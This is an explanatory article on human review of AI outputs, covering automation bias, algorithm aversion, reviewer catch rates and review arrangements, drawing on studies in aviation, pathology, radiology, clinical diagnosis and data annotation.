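# Human review of AI outputs: reviewer agreement, label ownership and uncritical acceptance

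## What human review of AI outputs is and how it fails

Human review of AI outputs is the practice of having a person check what an AI system produces and decide whether to accept it before anyone relies on it. An annotator, for instance, goes through the categories that a model has assigned to posts in a dataset and corrects the wrong ones. A radiologist compares a program's suggested diagnosis with the scan and signs the report. A benefits caseworker receives a system's recommendation to refuse a claim and either approves the recommendation or sends it back. These jobs differ greatly in training, time per item and the consequences of a mistake.

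*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes three positions for the human overseer: in the loop, approving each decision; on the loop, monitoring and stepping in on exceptions; or over the loop, setting objectives and reviewing aggregate performance. The review described above puts the person in the loop. Over-the-loop oversight scales well but reveals harm to individuals late. A person in the loop can stop a wrong decision before it takes effect, but only if they examine it.

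### Terms

A *reviewer* is a person who checks an AI system's output and can accept, change or reject it. A *label* is the answer attached to an item, such as a category, grade, diagnosis or verdict. An item may have several labels, one from the model and others from people, and the *label of record* is the one that stands after the review. A *blind label* is one that a person writes without having seen the model's answer. Scoring a reviewer or a model requires a *reference answer*, the answer that counts as correct. It sometimes comes from a biopsy or an audit, but often it is only another expert's opinion, which can also be wrong.

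*Label ownership* has no settled definition. Here it covers four things: who writes a label first, whose label stands if nobody acts, who may change it, and who is accountable for it. An organization can decide these separately, so a label may have no single owner. In the benefits office, the model might write the first label, and its recommendation might take effect after ten days unless someone objects. Only a senior caseworker might be allowed to reverse it, while the junior caseworker who signed the letter might have to defend it on appeal.

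When several reviewers label the same items, *inter-rater agreement* measures how often they give the same label, either raw or corrected for chance. *Cohen's kappa* is a common chance-corrected measure for two reviewers. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than their label frequencies would give by chance. High agreement doesn't show that the labels are correct, because reviewers can accept the same wrong output.

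### Four outcomes of a review

The output in front of the reviewer is either right or wrong, and the reviewer either keeps it or does not.

| | Reviewer keeps the output | Reviewer rejects or changes it |
|---|---|---|
| **Output is right** | Right answer kept | Right answer spoiled |
| **Output is wrong** | Wrong answer passed | Wrong answer caught |

The *catch rate* is the share of wrong outputs (the bottom row) that the reviewer rejects or corrects. The *false rejection rate* is the share of correct outputs (the top row) that the reviewer rejects or changes. The *override rate* covers both rows and is the share of all outputs that the reviewer rejects or changes, rightly or wrongly. A review log is enough to compute it, but it is hard to interpret, because a reviewer who changes 5 percent of outputs may be catching errors or spoiling right answers. Distinguishing the two requires reference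 answers. One way to measure the catch rate is to place *seeded errors*, outputs known to be wrong, in the review queue and count how many the reviewer rejects or corrects.

When there are more than two possible labels, a reviewer can catch an error and still leave an incorrect label on record. For example, a physician may reject a wrong diagnosis and replace it with another wrong one. This cannot happen with yes/no labels, because changing a wrong answer always produces the right one.

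A reviewer who passes a wrong answer might have made the same error alone, so not every such error is due to the system's influence. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on AI advice in pathology, describes a stricter measure that Goddard and colleagues proposed in 2012. They counted "negative consultations," in which a person starts with the right judgment and gives it up for the system's wrong one. Counting these requires a blind label for each item, which an ordinary review does not produce.

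### Automation bias and its opposite

*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow an automated system's output instead of doing one's own checking. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) adds that the user discounts information that contradicts the output. The bias takes two forms. In an error of commission, the person acts on wrong advice, as when the caseworker approves a refusal that the file does not support. In an error of omission, the person misses something because the system did not flag it, as when the radiologist overlooks a shadow that the program left unmarked.

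Not every such mistake is automation bias. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, apply the term only when someone with the expertise for the role could have recognized evidence against the system's output with reasonable effort. A fraud team that sees only the claims its software has flagged has no evidence about the others, so the frauds it misses among them are a fault of the design. The same is true of mistakes by an operator whose workload leaves no realistic time to check. *Rubber-stamping*, approving outputs without examining them, can therefore come from automation bias or from a queue that allows only a few seconds per item, and more careful reviewers would help only with the first.

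*Anchoring* is a related effect in which a number or answer that someone has already seen pulls their later judgment toward it. An anchored teacher still reads the essay, but after seeing the model's grade of 70, she gives it 66 instead of the 55 she would otherwise have given.

People also make the opposite error, *algorithm aversion*, which is the tendency to discount or override an algorithm's advice, often after seeing it make a mistake, even when the algorithm performs better than the person. It produces the spoiled right answers in the table above. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), a review of research on human-AI collaboration, calls automation bias often the more dangerous of the two, whereas *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which deals with military decision aids, holds that aversion can be equally harmful. Which does more harm seems to depend on how often the model is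 right and how serious a missed error would be. If a model is right on nine items out of ten, a reviewer has nine chances to spoil a right answer for every chance to catch a wrong one, so even a mild aversion can do considerable harm. If a single missed error can kill a patient, automation bias may do more harm.

### The cockpit experiments

Research on automation bias began in aviation. In a 1992 simulator study by Mosier and colleagues, which Jovchevski and colleagues recount, an automated checklist advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire. Seventy-five percent of them did so, compared with 25 percent of pilots using a traditional checklist.

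This left open whether an aid also makes people less watchful for events that it does not announce. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared error rates on a simulated flight task with and without a computer aid. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, appears to describe the same experiment in more detail. Eighty undergraduates completed eight short flights on a desktop simulator. They kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, pressed a button when their aircraft passed certain points on a map, and watched four gauges for readings in the red zone. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. The experimenters told this group that the aid could fail but that the gauges and the map were always accurate. Out of 100 events, the aid gave no prompt on six and a wrong directive on six others, but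 the screen always showed the information needed to respond correctly.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, and students without it missed 0.18. Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000), a press account of the published paper, reports these rates as 41 and 3 percent. In her discussion, Skitka puts the aided group's accuracy on these events at 65 percent, but her reported mean works out to 59 percent. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong directives, or 65 percent, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six. On average, the students believed the aid was right about 82 percent of the time, below the true figure of 94 percent, and still let it replace their own checking, so blind faith in the machine does not explain the result.

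Yet the aided group did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 compared with 83.68 for the unaided group. It gained about 11 correct responses on the 88 events where the aid worked and lost about 6 on the 12 where it failed. At those rates, an aid that failed on roughly one event in five would have given no net benefit, although people might well trust such an aid less and check it more. A total score can therefore improve even when reviewers get much worse at handling the system errors they are there to catch.

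The subjects were students doing an artificial task for course credit, so the percentages do not apply to a hospital or a claims office. Unlike the students, a reviewer of diagnoses has no gauge that is always right. Professional training may not prevent such errors, however. Aviation Today also describes simulated flights in which virtually all of the pilots shut down an engine after a false fire warning. In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said that the warning alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. Only more recent experiments can show how often professionals now accept wrong answers from AI systems.

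Reviewers do not necessarily make fewer errors when the system is more accurate. *What is Human in Judgment?* cites a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which reported that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with aids that were constantly highly accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied. This may be because a person who never sees the system fail has little occasion to practice checking it.

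### Weak and strong automation bias

The figures above count people who followed a wrong directive but do not show whether they had looked at the gauges. Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish the two cases. In *weak* automation bias, the person follows the system without consulting accessible evidence against it. In *strong* automation bias, the person knows of that evidence and follows the system anyway. They regard the weak form as a kind of negligence and the strong form as deference, in which the person gives the system's judgment more authority than the evidence or their own assessment.

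The early evidence points mostly to the weak form. In a follow-up study, Skitka gave 70 students a written scenario in which a computer and the engine gauges disagreed about which of two engines to shut down. She told them how reliable each source was and varied the figures over 18 choices. The average score was 0.01 on a scale from −1 (always follow the gauges) to +1 (always follow the computer). When they could see both sources, most students went with the more reliable one. Skitka concluded that people in the simulator had probably failed to check the gauges, rather than checked them and discounted what they saw.

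Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, tested this more directly. In their second experiment, 88 engineering students supervised a simulated life-support system with an aid that diagnosed faults. At the end of the session, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis. As soon as a student accepted or rejected the diagnosis, the experimenters stopped the simulation and asked what the student had seen. Of the eleven students who accepted it, six had not opened all the data needed to check it. Four had opened all the data but could not correctly report what it showed. Only one had noticed that the data contradicted the diagnosis and accepted it anyway.

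These numbers are small, but the four students in the middle are a problem for anyone who monitors reviewers. They fit neither form neatly, because they consulted the evidence but were not aware of what it showed. In a log of their clicks, their check would have looked complete. Prior experience with the aid also mattered. Of the 44 students who had never seen it fail, 9 accepted the wrong diagnosis, compared with 2 of the 44 who had seen it fail once before.

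The evidence for the strong form comes from studies in which people commit to a view before they see the advice. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a pathology experiment in which experts gave up a correct estimate for a wrong AI suggestion in 38 of 560 assisted estimates. They also cite a trust game that Klingbeil and colleagues ran in 2024. Among players who had judged a partner very unlikely to cooperate, 6 percent cooperated without advice, and 44 percent cooperated when they received encouragement to do so that was labeled as coming from an AI. The same advice from a human expert had no significant effect.

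Such deference may be rational when a person is unsure and knows that the system has a good record. But Jovchevski and colleagues argue that trust is excessive when it goes beyond what the system's actual abilities warrant, however confident the person feels. In their example, a loan officer thinks an applicant with irregular income is creditworthy but follows the scoring system's high-risk rating, even though he knows that the system learned from data with few such applicants.

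The example is convincing because the officer knows of a specific weakness that bears on the case. The pathology count is weaker evidence, because in the same experiment 29 of the experts' switches to the AI's answer improved accuracy. If a system is right more often than the person, always deferring to it can be sensible even though some switches will be wrong. Those wrong switches show that the advice did harm in particular cases. To show that the expert trusted the system too much, we would also need to know how good it was on cases of that kind and what the expert knew about it.

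A reviewer who never opens the file may need more time or a reason to open it, but neither will help a reviewer who has read the file and deferred to the AI. Alberdi et al. (2009) warn that the term "over-reliance" can mislead because it suggests solutions such as training or new procedures, which do not address all the causes of the behavior.

### A running example

Suppose a model answers 1,000 yes/no questions, such as whether an insurance claim meets the terms of a policy. The correct answer is yes for 500 and no for the other 500. The model gets 900 right, and its 100 errors are split evenly between yes and no items. A reviewer working without the model is right 80 percent of the time on both kinds of item. When shown the model's answers, the reviewer accepts 70 percent of them without checking and judges the remaining 30 percent of items as if working alone.

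The numbers are illustrative and rest on two simplifying assumptions. The first is that the reviewer cannot tell which outputs deserve a closer look, so the 70 percent applies equally to right and wrong ones. The second is that the reviewer judges the items the model got wrong as accurately as the rest. This is probably generous, since questions that a model gets wrong may also be difficult for people. The example includes only the weak kind of bias, so the reviewer never accepts an output after examining it and finding it wrong.

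## How often expert reviewers accept a wrong AI answer

In the running example, the model gets 100 of its 1,000 answers wrong. The reviewer accepts 70 of these without checking and examines the other 30, rejecting 24 and mistakenly accepting 6. So the reviewer accepts 76 wrong answers, and the catch rate is 24 percent.

Someone with no data of their own could start by assuming that experts will accept between a quarter and a half of an AI's wrong answers, and more if the reviewers are inexperienced or the answers are hard to check. This is a rough judgment from experiments that differ too much to average. Their headline figures range from about 7 percent to about 80 percent, partly because the reviewers behaved differently and partly because the researchers counted different things.

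### What the percentages count

The reviewer in the running example could appear in a paper with any of these error rates:

| What the researcher counts | Number | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers that stand, as a share of wrong outputs | 76 of 100 | 76% |
| Wrong answers that stand, as a share of all outputs | 76 of 1,000 | 7.6% |
| Right judgments given up for a wrong output, as a share of all outputs | 56 of 1,000 | 5.6% |

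Working alone, this reviewer would be right on 80 of the 100 items that the model got wrong. They accept the model's answer without checking on 70 percent of those 80, which gives the 56. That figure leaves out the 20 items the reviewer would have got wrong anyway.

The 7 percent in *Stuck on Suggestions* is a rate of this last kind. Twenty-eight pathology experts, most with more than 15 years of experience, estimated the percentage of tumor cells in 20 tissue images. Two weeks later they assessed the same images again with an AI's estimate on the screen. The researchers counted an estimate as right if it fell on the same side of 25 percent as the reference answer, because one kind of DNA test requires at least 25 percent tumor cells. The 38 harmful and 29 helpful changes mentioned earlier are based on this measure and come from 560 assisted assessments.

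The 560 assessments include those in which the AI was right, so the experts had no wrong answer to accept. If the AI had been on the wrong side of the threshold for 5 of the 20 images, the experts would have seen 140 wrong predictions and abandoned a correct judgment in 27 percent of those cases. If it had been wrong on 10 images, the figure would be 14 percent. Older studies in other medical specialties found rates of 6 to 11 percent with the same method, so those rates also include assessments in which the AI was right.

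Some of the 38 changes may have had nothing to do with the AI. An expert who estimates 24 percent one day may well estimate 27 percent two weeks later without any advice, and the study had no group that repeated the task unaided. The same applies to the 29 improvements.

The AI's estimates do seem to have influenced the experts, though. In a statistical model of the final estimates, the experts' own earlier estimate had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's had a weight of 0.44. At those weights, an expert who first said 20 percent and then saw 40 percent would end up near 29 percent. That would move the verdict across the threshold even though the expert had not adopted the AI's answer. The weight of 0.44 is probably somewhat too high, because an accurate AI estimate would resemble a fresh human estimate even if the expert had never seen it.

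The choice of denominator also matters in *What is Human in Judgment?*, which compares 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Participants saw an aircraft for 7 or 10 seconds and classified it as friendly or hostile by the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9 percent of the trials with AI advice, and the public did so in 9.0 percent. But the advice was wrong in only about half of those trials. In the trials with wrong AI advice alone, the rates were 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for the public, after adjusting for differences between the groups.

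Even these rates include people who had already chosen the wrong answer before the AI agreed with them. They could not switch from right to wrong, so they lower the rate even though they did not resist the AI's answer. To estimate how many wrong answers will stand, a review manager would have to count them along with the people who switched.

### The cost of planted errors

Some researchers compare how well people work when given good and bad advice, instead of counting accepted answers. Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, ran a randomized trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o alongside conventional resources.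 Half of the physicians received unmodified, error-free recommendations. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases. Three physicians who did not know the group assignments then scored the answers on the diagnoses considered, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

Physicians given error-free recommendations scored 84.9 percent on average, and those given flawed ones scored 73.3 percent, a raw difference of 11.6 points. Accounts of the trial also cite a 14-point loss, which is the adjusted difference (95 percent confidence interval, 8.3 to 19.7 points). The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5 percent of cases with error-free advice and 76.1 percent with flawed advice, an adjusted difference of 18.3 points.

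These averages understate the loss on the three cases with planted errors, because both groups had sound advice on the other three. If the groups did equally well on the sound cases, the loss on the flawed ones was twice the average. Scores on the flawed cases would have dropped by about 23 points, and the first-choice diagnosis would still have been right about 62 percent of the time. Using ChatGPT was also optional, and NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70 percent of participants in each group consulted it. Those who read a wrong recommendation therefore probably did worse than the average suggests.

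The trial was small. According to its protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, 50 people enrolled, but the results cover only 44, and the missing six could affect the findings if they differed between the groups. GPT-4o is now well behind the best systems, but this is less of a problem because the researchers planted the errors, so the result does not depend on how often the model makes mistakes.

A more serious limitation is that every physician had access to advice. The comparison group had correct recommendations, which presumably helped them, so the 14-point gap combines the harm from wrong advice with the loss of help from right advice. If physicians without any AI would also have scored 73 percent, the flawed recommendations did not lower scores below what physicians would have achieved alone.

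*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review on AI in medical education, describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 healthcare professionals. Correct AI recommendations made an accurate decision far more likely, but incorrect ones pushed accuracy significantly below the level the professionals had reached without AI. Whether AI helps a reviewer who sees both kinds depends on how many of the recommendations are wrong.

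### Wrong AI advice or wrong advice in general

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that the Qazi trial shows the effect of wrong information in general rather than of automation in particular. A physician might make the same error after reading the same mistaken recommendation in a colleague's referral letter. The trial doesn't rule this out, because all the recommendations came from ChatGPT and the groups differed only in whether some were wrong.

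To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to give physicians the same cases with the same planted errors, but tell some that the recommendations came from an AI and others that they came from a human specialist. A third group would get no advice. The drop in accuracy below the unaided group would measure the harm from wrong information, and the difference between the AI and specialist groups would show how much of that harm came from the AI label.

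The West Point study made part of this comparison by presenting the same kind of advice as coming from either an AI or a human analyst. Members of the public changed 12.1 percent of their answers after AI advice and 11.1 percent after human advice. Cadets changed 6.5 and 6.1 percent. Neither difference was statistically significant. These figures combine responses to right and wrong advice, and their exact levels are uncertain because the paper's summary statistics give overall switching rates about twice as high. Still, there is little sign in them that people changed their answers because the advice came from an AI.

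By contrast, in the trust game by Klingbeil and colleagues, described earlier, only the AI's encouragement had a significant effect. The two tasks have little in common. Someone who cannot see an aircraft's tail clearly has reason to welcome any second opinion, whereas a player deciding whether to trust a stranger may think that an AI knows something a human adviser could not. The label probably matters in some tasks and not in others. For diagnosis, Gaube and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI Say*, carried out much of the comparison that the objection calls for. They gave physicians chest X-ray cases with accurate or deliberately inaccurate advice, attributed either to an AI or to a human expert. Inaccurate advice lowered diagnostic accuracy under both labels.

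The objection is therefore a good reason not to call the whole loss automation bias. The loss is just as large for a hospital that uses such a system, because the patient receives the wrong diagnosis either way. But the objection matters when choosing a remedy. If physicians believe a plausible recommendation whoever makes it, a course about the weaknesses of AI addresses only part of the problem. The physicians in the trial had taken such a course and still lost accuracy, but because all of them had taken it, we cannot tell from the trial whether they would have done even worse without it.

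### Experts and crowdworkers

*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) found some evidence that automation bias mostly affects people who know or care little about the task. It compared studies that had found the bias with four that had not. Of the studies that had found it, five used paid crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, who judged matters in which they had no stake or expertise, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. In two others, people with medical knowledge did an unfamiliar job, such as assigning topics to medical articles. Another three gave experts a task like their real work and found much weaker evidence of the bias. All four studies that found no bias also tested experts on their own kind of task.

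Ziadeh and Knoche suggest that people without a reason to care do the bare minimum. This is plausible for crowdworkers, who often earn more by working faster. But their survey counts studies without pooling the results, and it reports nine studies with evidence of bias but then classifies ten. Experts are also harder to recruit in large numbers than crowdworkers, and a study with few participants can easily miss a real effect.

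The experiments with medical experts support the claim only in part. The pathology study fits it well, because the participants routinely estimate tumor cells in their work and moved to the AI's side of the threshold in only 67 of 560 assessments, whether the AI was right or wrong. The Qazi trial fits less well, because physicians routinely make diagnoses and their accuracy still dropped, although the cases were written and no patient was waiting.

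An earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues contradicts the claim if it is taken as a general rule. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, reports that 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The researchers chose a suggested rating for each mammogram, which the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

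| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists gave a wrong rating more than half the time when the AI's suggestion was wrong. Not all of these errors came from accepting the suggestion, because BI-RADS has several categories and a reader can reject one wrong category and choose another. The same readers also departed from a correct suggestion in roughly one in five cases, a high false rejection rate. Some other experiments have found that radiologists give AI too little weight, and these figures show that the same group of readers can both accept wrong suggestions and reject correct ones.

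*Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, cites an older study of real patients' electrocardiograms in which software had wrongly reported atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in about a quarter of cases, and 10 percent led to unnecessary drug treatment. Clinicians made these errors even though reading electrocardiograms is routine work for them and mistakes affected patients' care.

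Results from a trial in working clinics are more favorable. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared notes by physicians who had a chatbot's report about the patient with notes by physicians who did not. A classifier could hardly tell the two sets apart, so physicians probably did not copy the reports wholesale. But the analysis did not examine what physicians did when the report was wrong, so it does not show how often they caught errors.

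Experience within a profession seems to help. When the AI's suggestion was wrong in the mammography experiment, the share of correct ratings was more than twice as high among experienced participants as among inexperienced ones. In the pathology study, reliance on the AI, measured from 0 (ignoring it) to 1 (adopting its estimate), fell by 0.06 with each step up through four bands of experience. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* also reports more false agreement with the AI among junior trainees and non-specialists. An organization that gives AI review to its newest staff because the work seems easy should expect them to catch fewer errors.

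It is less clear why the West Point cadets were more resistant than the public. They had learned more about AI and were better at the task. In practice rounds without time pressure, the cadets classified 77 percent of the aircraft correctly, while the public classified 52 percent correctly, barely better than chance. People who are guessing have good reason to follow advice, but the difference between the groups remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores and AI background, and neither of these predicted who would follow wrong advice. Military training may account for some of the gap, as may the timing of the surveys (2022 for the public and 2025 for the cadets) or the fact that fewer than half of the invited cadets took part.

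The cadets changed 8.5 percent of their answers when told that the adviser had been extensively tested and 4.6 percent when told that it was still in testing. The description made almost no difference to how often members of the public changed theirs. Following a tested system more readily is sensible if the description is accurate, but it means an organization's assurances about its AI can affect how critically people review it.

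The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of trials. This is hard to accept as a measure of aversion. The number of trials is about the same as the number of all easier rounds with AI advice, so it seems to include rounds in which the participant already agreed with the AI and simply kept the right answer, which is not a rejection of advice.

### Difficulty, time and the AI's record

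Some AI answers are much easier to check than others. A reviewer can check a highlighted spelling mistake against the text, but cannot yet check a prediction that a patient will recover within a year. Ziadeh and Knoche note that most of the studies that found automation bias involved predictions of this kind. They also cite experiments in which people relied more on AI as the number of variables rose from four to twelve. People tend to rely on AI most in cases of medium severity, where the evidence conflicts, and least in extreme cases, where the answer is obvious without it. The same reviewers using the same model will therefore probably accept answers uncritically more often in a queue of borderline insurance claims than in one that covers the full range.

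In the pathology study, the experts assessed half of the images under a ten-second countdown. They changed a right answer to a wrong one equally often with and without the countdown, in 19 of 280 cases each. But their reliance on the AI rose under time pressure from 0.48 to 0.54 on the scale from 0 to 1, a statistically significant increase. When they gave up a right answer, their new estimate was off by an average of 27.8 percentage points with the countdown, compared with 19.4 without it.

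This last difference could be due to chance, since it rests on 19 cases in each condition and the errors varied widely. The equal counts are also weak evidence, because a moderate increase could easily go undetected in so few cases. A countdown is not quite the same as the pressure in a busy clinic, which comes from the number of cases still waiting. The increase in reliance is the best supported of the three results, and a manager who tracked only how often the verdict changed would have missed it.

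The share of errors that reviewers catch probably also depends on how often the AI is wrong. Errors were far more common in these experiments than they would be in a system that an organization had chosen for its accuracy. Half of the recommendations were wrong in the flawed arm of the Qazi trial, about half in the West Point study, and 30 percent in the main part of the mammography experiment, compared with 10 percent in the running example. Lyell and Coiera found that people make more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate aids, which suggests that reviewers could catch a smaller share of errors in a more accurate system than participants did in most of these experiments. Reviewers could still accept fewer wrong answers in total, because the system would produce fewer.

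### Learning from outcomes

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether reviewers improve when they see how their decisions turn out. Each physician, recruited online, saw 60 fictitious patients. An AI had supposedly classified 30 of them as highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 as having low sensitivity. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. The classification was worthless because the drug worked no better in one group than in the other.

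In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70 percent of patients recovered with the drug and 20 percent without it. The physicians gave it to 89.3 percent of the "high" patients but only 55.7 percent of the "low" ones. Afterwards, they rated its effectiveness from 0 to 100, where the correct answer for both groups was 50. They rated it 69.5 for the "high" group and 51 for the "low" group. Their rating for the "low" group was almost exactly right, but on average they had withheld the drug from about ten more "low" patients than "high" patients, which meant about five fewer recoveries.

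The second experiment, with 118 physicians, used a drug that had no effect; 70 percent of patients recovered with or without it. The physicians still gave it to 78.3 percent of the "high" patients and 36.8 percent of the "low" ones, and rated its effectiveness at 67.6 and 47.2 respectively, though the correct rating was 0.

The AI's labels explain only part of this overrating. People often overrate a useless treatment when most patients recover anyway, and the researchers chose a high recovery rate for that reason. The study had no group that saw no classification, so only the difference of about 20 points between "high" and "low" patients can be attributed to the labels. Part of the explanation may be that the physicians' choices limited what they could learn. They treated about 23 of the 30 "high" patients, which left only about seven untreated ones for comparison. But they treated about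 11 of the "low" patients and left about 19 untreated, which was enough to see that the drug made little difference. They still rated it near the middle of the scale for those patients.

The physicians also had much less information than they would in a clinic. They knew nothing about each patient except the AI's label, and nobody told them whether the AI had been tested. Vinas and colleagues think the physicians probably assumed it had passed such tests. Physicians who had a medical history to read, or who knew the system was experimental, might have questioned it sooner.

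In the first experiment, neither the physicians' general attitude to AI nor their rating of this system's reliability significantly affected how often they gave the drug. Asking reviewers whether they trust the AI may therefore be a poor way to find those who follow it too readily.

Most reviewers receive less feedback than these physicians did. A caseworker who approves the system's wrongful refusal of a benefits claim may never learn of the error unless the claimant appeals.

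## Deciding who writes the label first

In some of the experiments above, participants saw the AI's answer from the start. In others, including the West Point study, they committed to their own answer before seeing any advice. Anyone who sets up a review has to make the same choice and decide whose label stands if the reviewer does nothing. There are five main ways to arrange this.

| Arrangement | Who writes first | Whose label stands by default |
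|---|---|---|
| Approve or reject | The model | The model's, unless the reviewer rejects it |
| Forced choice | The model suggests | Nobody's, until the reviewer selects a label |
| Answer first | The reviewer | The reviewer's first answer, unless they revise it |
| Separate labels | The model and the reviewer, independently | The shared label if they agree, otherwise an adjudicator's |
| Two model outputs | Two models | The shared output if they agree, otherwise the reviewer's choice |

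### Approve or reject

The model labels every item, and a reviewer checks all or a sample of the labels, accepting or rejecting each one. This usually takes the least work, because the reviewer only has to judge an existing answer and every item has a label even if nobody reviews it. The risk is that reviewers approve labels without checking them properly, especially if rejecting a label takes more work than approving it. This arrangement works best for large volumes of labels where a single mistake does little harm.

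In *DOCKET*, Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026) used language models to label 42.3 million public comments on US federal regulations. The models extracted 13.6 million claims from the comments and judged, among other things, which part of a proposed rule each claim addressed. There were too many labels to review by hand, so human annotators checked 50 from each of eleven steps in the process and found 95 percent of them correct.

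The team also ran two smaller blind checks. On 52 pairs of claims, the annotators' labels matched the model's 87 percent of the time. On 70 cases about whether an agency had taken up a commenter's wording, they confirmed 80 percent of the model's labels. Anchoring may explain why these figures are lower than the 95 percent, but the blind checks covered only two of the eleven kinds of label, and those two may have been harder than average. To measure the effect of seeing the model's answer, annotators would have to label the same items with and without it.

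*Divide, Cache, Conquer* (Langner, Eliasz and colleagues, 2025) came closer to such a comparison, though with only two annotators. A model had marked which of 24 emotions and other qualities applied to each of 40 Polish text fragments, and the annotators corrected the labels they disagreed with. Agreement between the annotators, and between them and the model, was 70 to 80 percent. When the annotators then worked without the model's labels, agreement fell slightly and the work took about 50 percent longer. The team went back to showing the labels and had the annotators check another 160 fragments.

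The time saved is a good reason for that decision, but the higher agreement is not, because it may only mean that both annotators were relying on the model. The study had no independent reference answers to show which set of labels was better. Other teams may not save as much time, since Schroeder and colleagues found that language-model suggestions did not speed up annotators.

### Forced choice

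Under forced choice, the reviewer sees the model's suggestion but has to select a label from the full list instead of pressing an "approve" button. This adds perhaps a click per item, but the reviewer may select the suggested label as automatically as they would have approved it. With yes/no labels, forced choice is almost the same as an approve button. It makes more sense when there are several categories and the reviewer has to consider which one fits.

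*Project KALEIDOSCOPE* (Tan, Jaggi and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool built at GovTech, Singapore's government technology agency, for testing applications such as a chatbot that answers questions about HR policy. A language model proposes a label for each response and highlights the claims it assessed. The reviewer must then choose a label from the scoring options, a rule the developers adopted to reduce automation bias.

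It is unknown whether the rule works. Eight people tried the tool in a three-week pilot and reviewed about 40 responses in total. Five of the six who filled in a questionnaire said the tool made their evaluations more efficient. The pilot had no comparison group and did not test whether the labels were correct.

Kaleidoscope also lets a language model score responses automatically if its scores match the human labels well enough. If reviewers repeat the suggested labels, a model that makes the same mistakes as the one that suggested them could qualify. Labels used as reference answers for a model should therefore come from people who have not seen that model's output or a similar model's.

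### Answer first

The reviewer can label each item before seeing the model's answer, then see the answer and revise the label. This requires a full human judgment on every item, but the blind labels let the organization count how often reviewers give up a right answer for a wrong one. The main risk is that reviewers keep their first answer when the model is right.

Answering first is one form of *cognitive forcing*, which interrupts a quick judgment at the moment of decision so that the person thinks it through. Doctors' checklists and diagnostic time-outs have the same purpose. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three forms of it with 199 online participants. Each participant looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavor. A simulated AI recognized the right ingredient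 75 percent of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, or click a button to see it.

The table shows how often participants picked each ingredient when the AI was wrong.

| Condition | Picked the AI's wrong ingredient | Picked the right ingredient |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestion shown immediately | 64% | 8% |
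| Cognitive forcing, all three forms | 48% | 27% |
| No AI | n/a | 49% |

Cognitive forcing recovered a little less than half of the accuracy lost to wrong suggestions. But across all the questions, participants picked the right ingredient 57 percent of the time with forcing and 56 percent without it, so forcing must have reduced their accuracy on the questions where the AI was right. The three forms of forcing did not differ significantly, so a half-minute delay may work as well as answering first.

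In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) had participants judge defendants in a simulated court setting. Participants received support from a supposed AI either before or after they gave their own judgment. Incorrect support distorted their judgments more when it came first.

These participants were not professionals doing their own work. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar comparison with 19 veterinary radiologists. They looked at X-rays of 40 dogs and marked each of 33 possible findings as present or absent. Eleven saw the AI's assessment together with the image. The other eight recorded their own findings first and could revise them after seeing the AI's assessment.

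The radiologists' final answers matched the AI's on 91 percent of findings when they saw its assessment from the start and on 89 percent when they answered first. These totals are not very informative, because the AI marked only 11 percent of findings as present. Someone who marked every finding absent would also have matched it 89 percent of the time, and the form started with every answer set to "no." A better comparison uses only the findings the AI marked as present, of which radiologists reported 71 percent when they saw the assessment from the start and 65 percent when they answered first. Almost all of this difference came from findings that were not critical to the animal's health. On critical findings, the figures were 67 and 65 percent.

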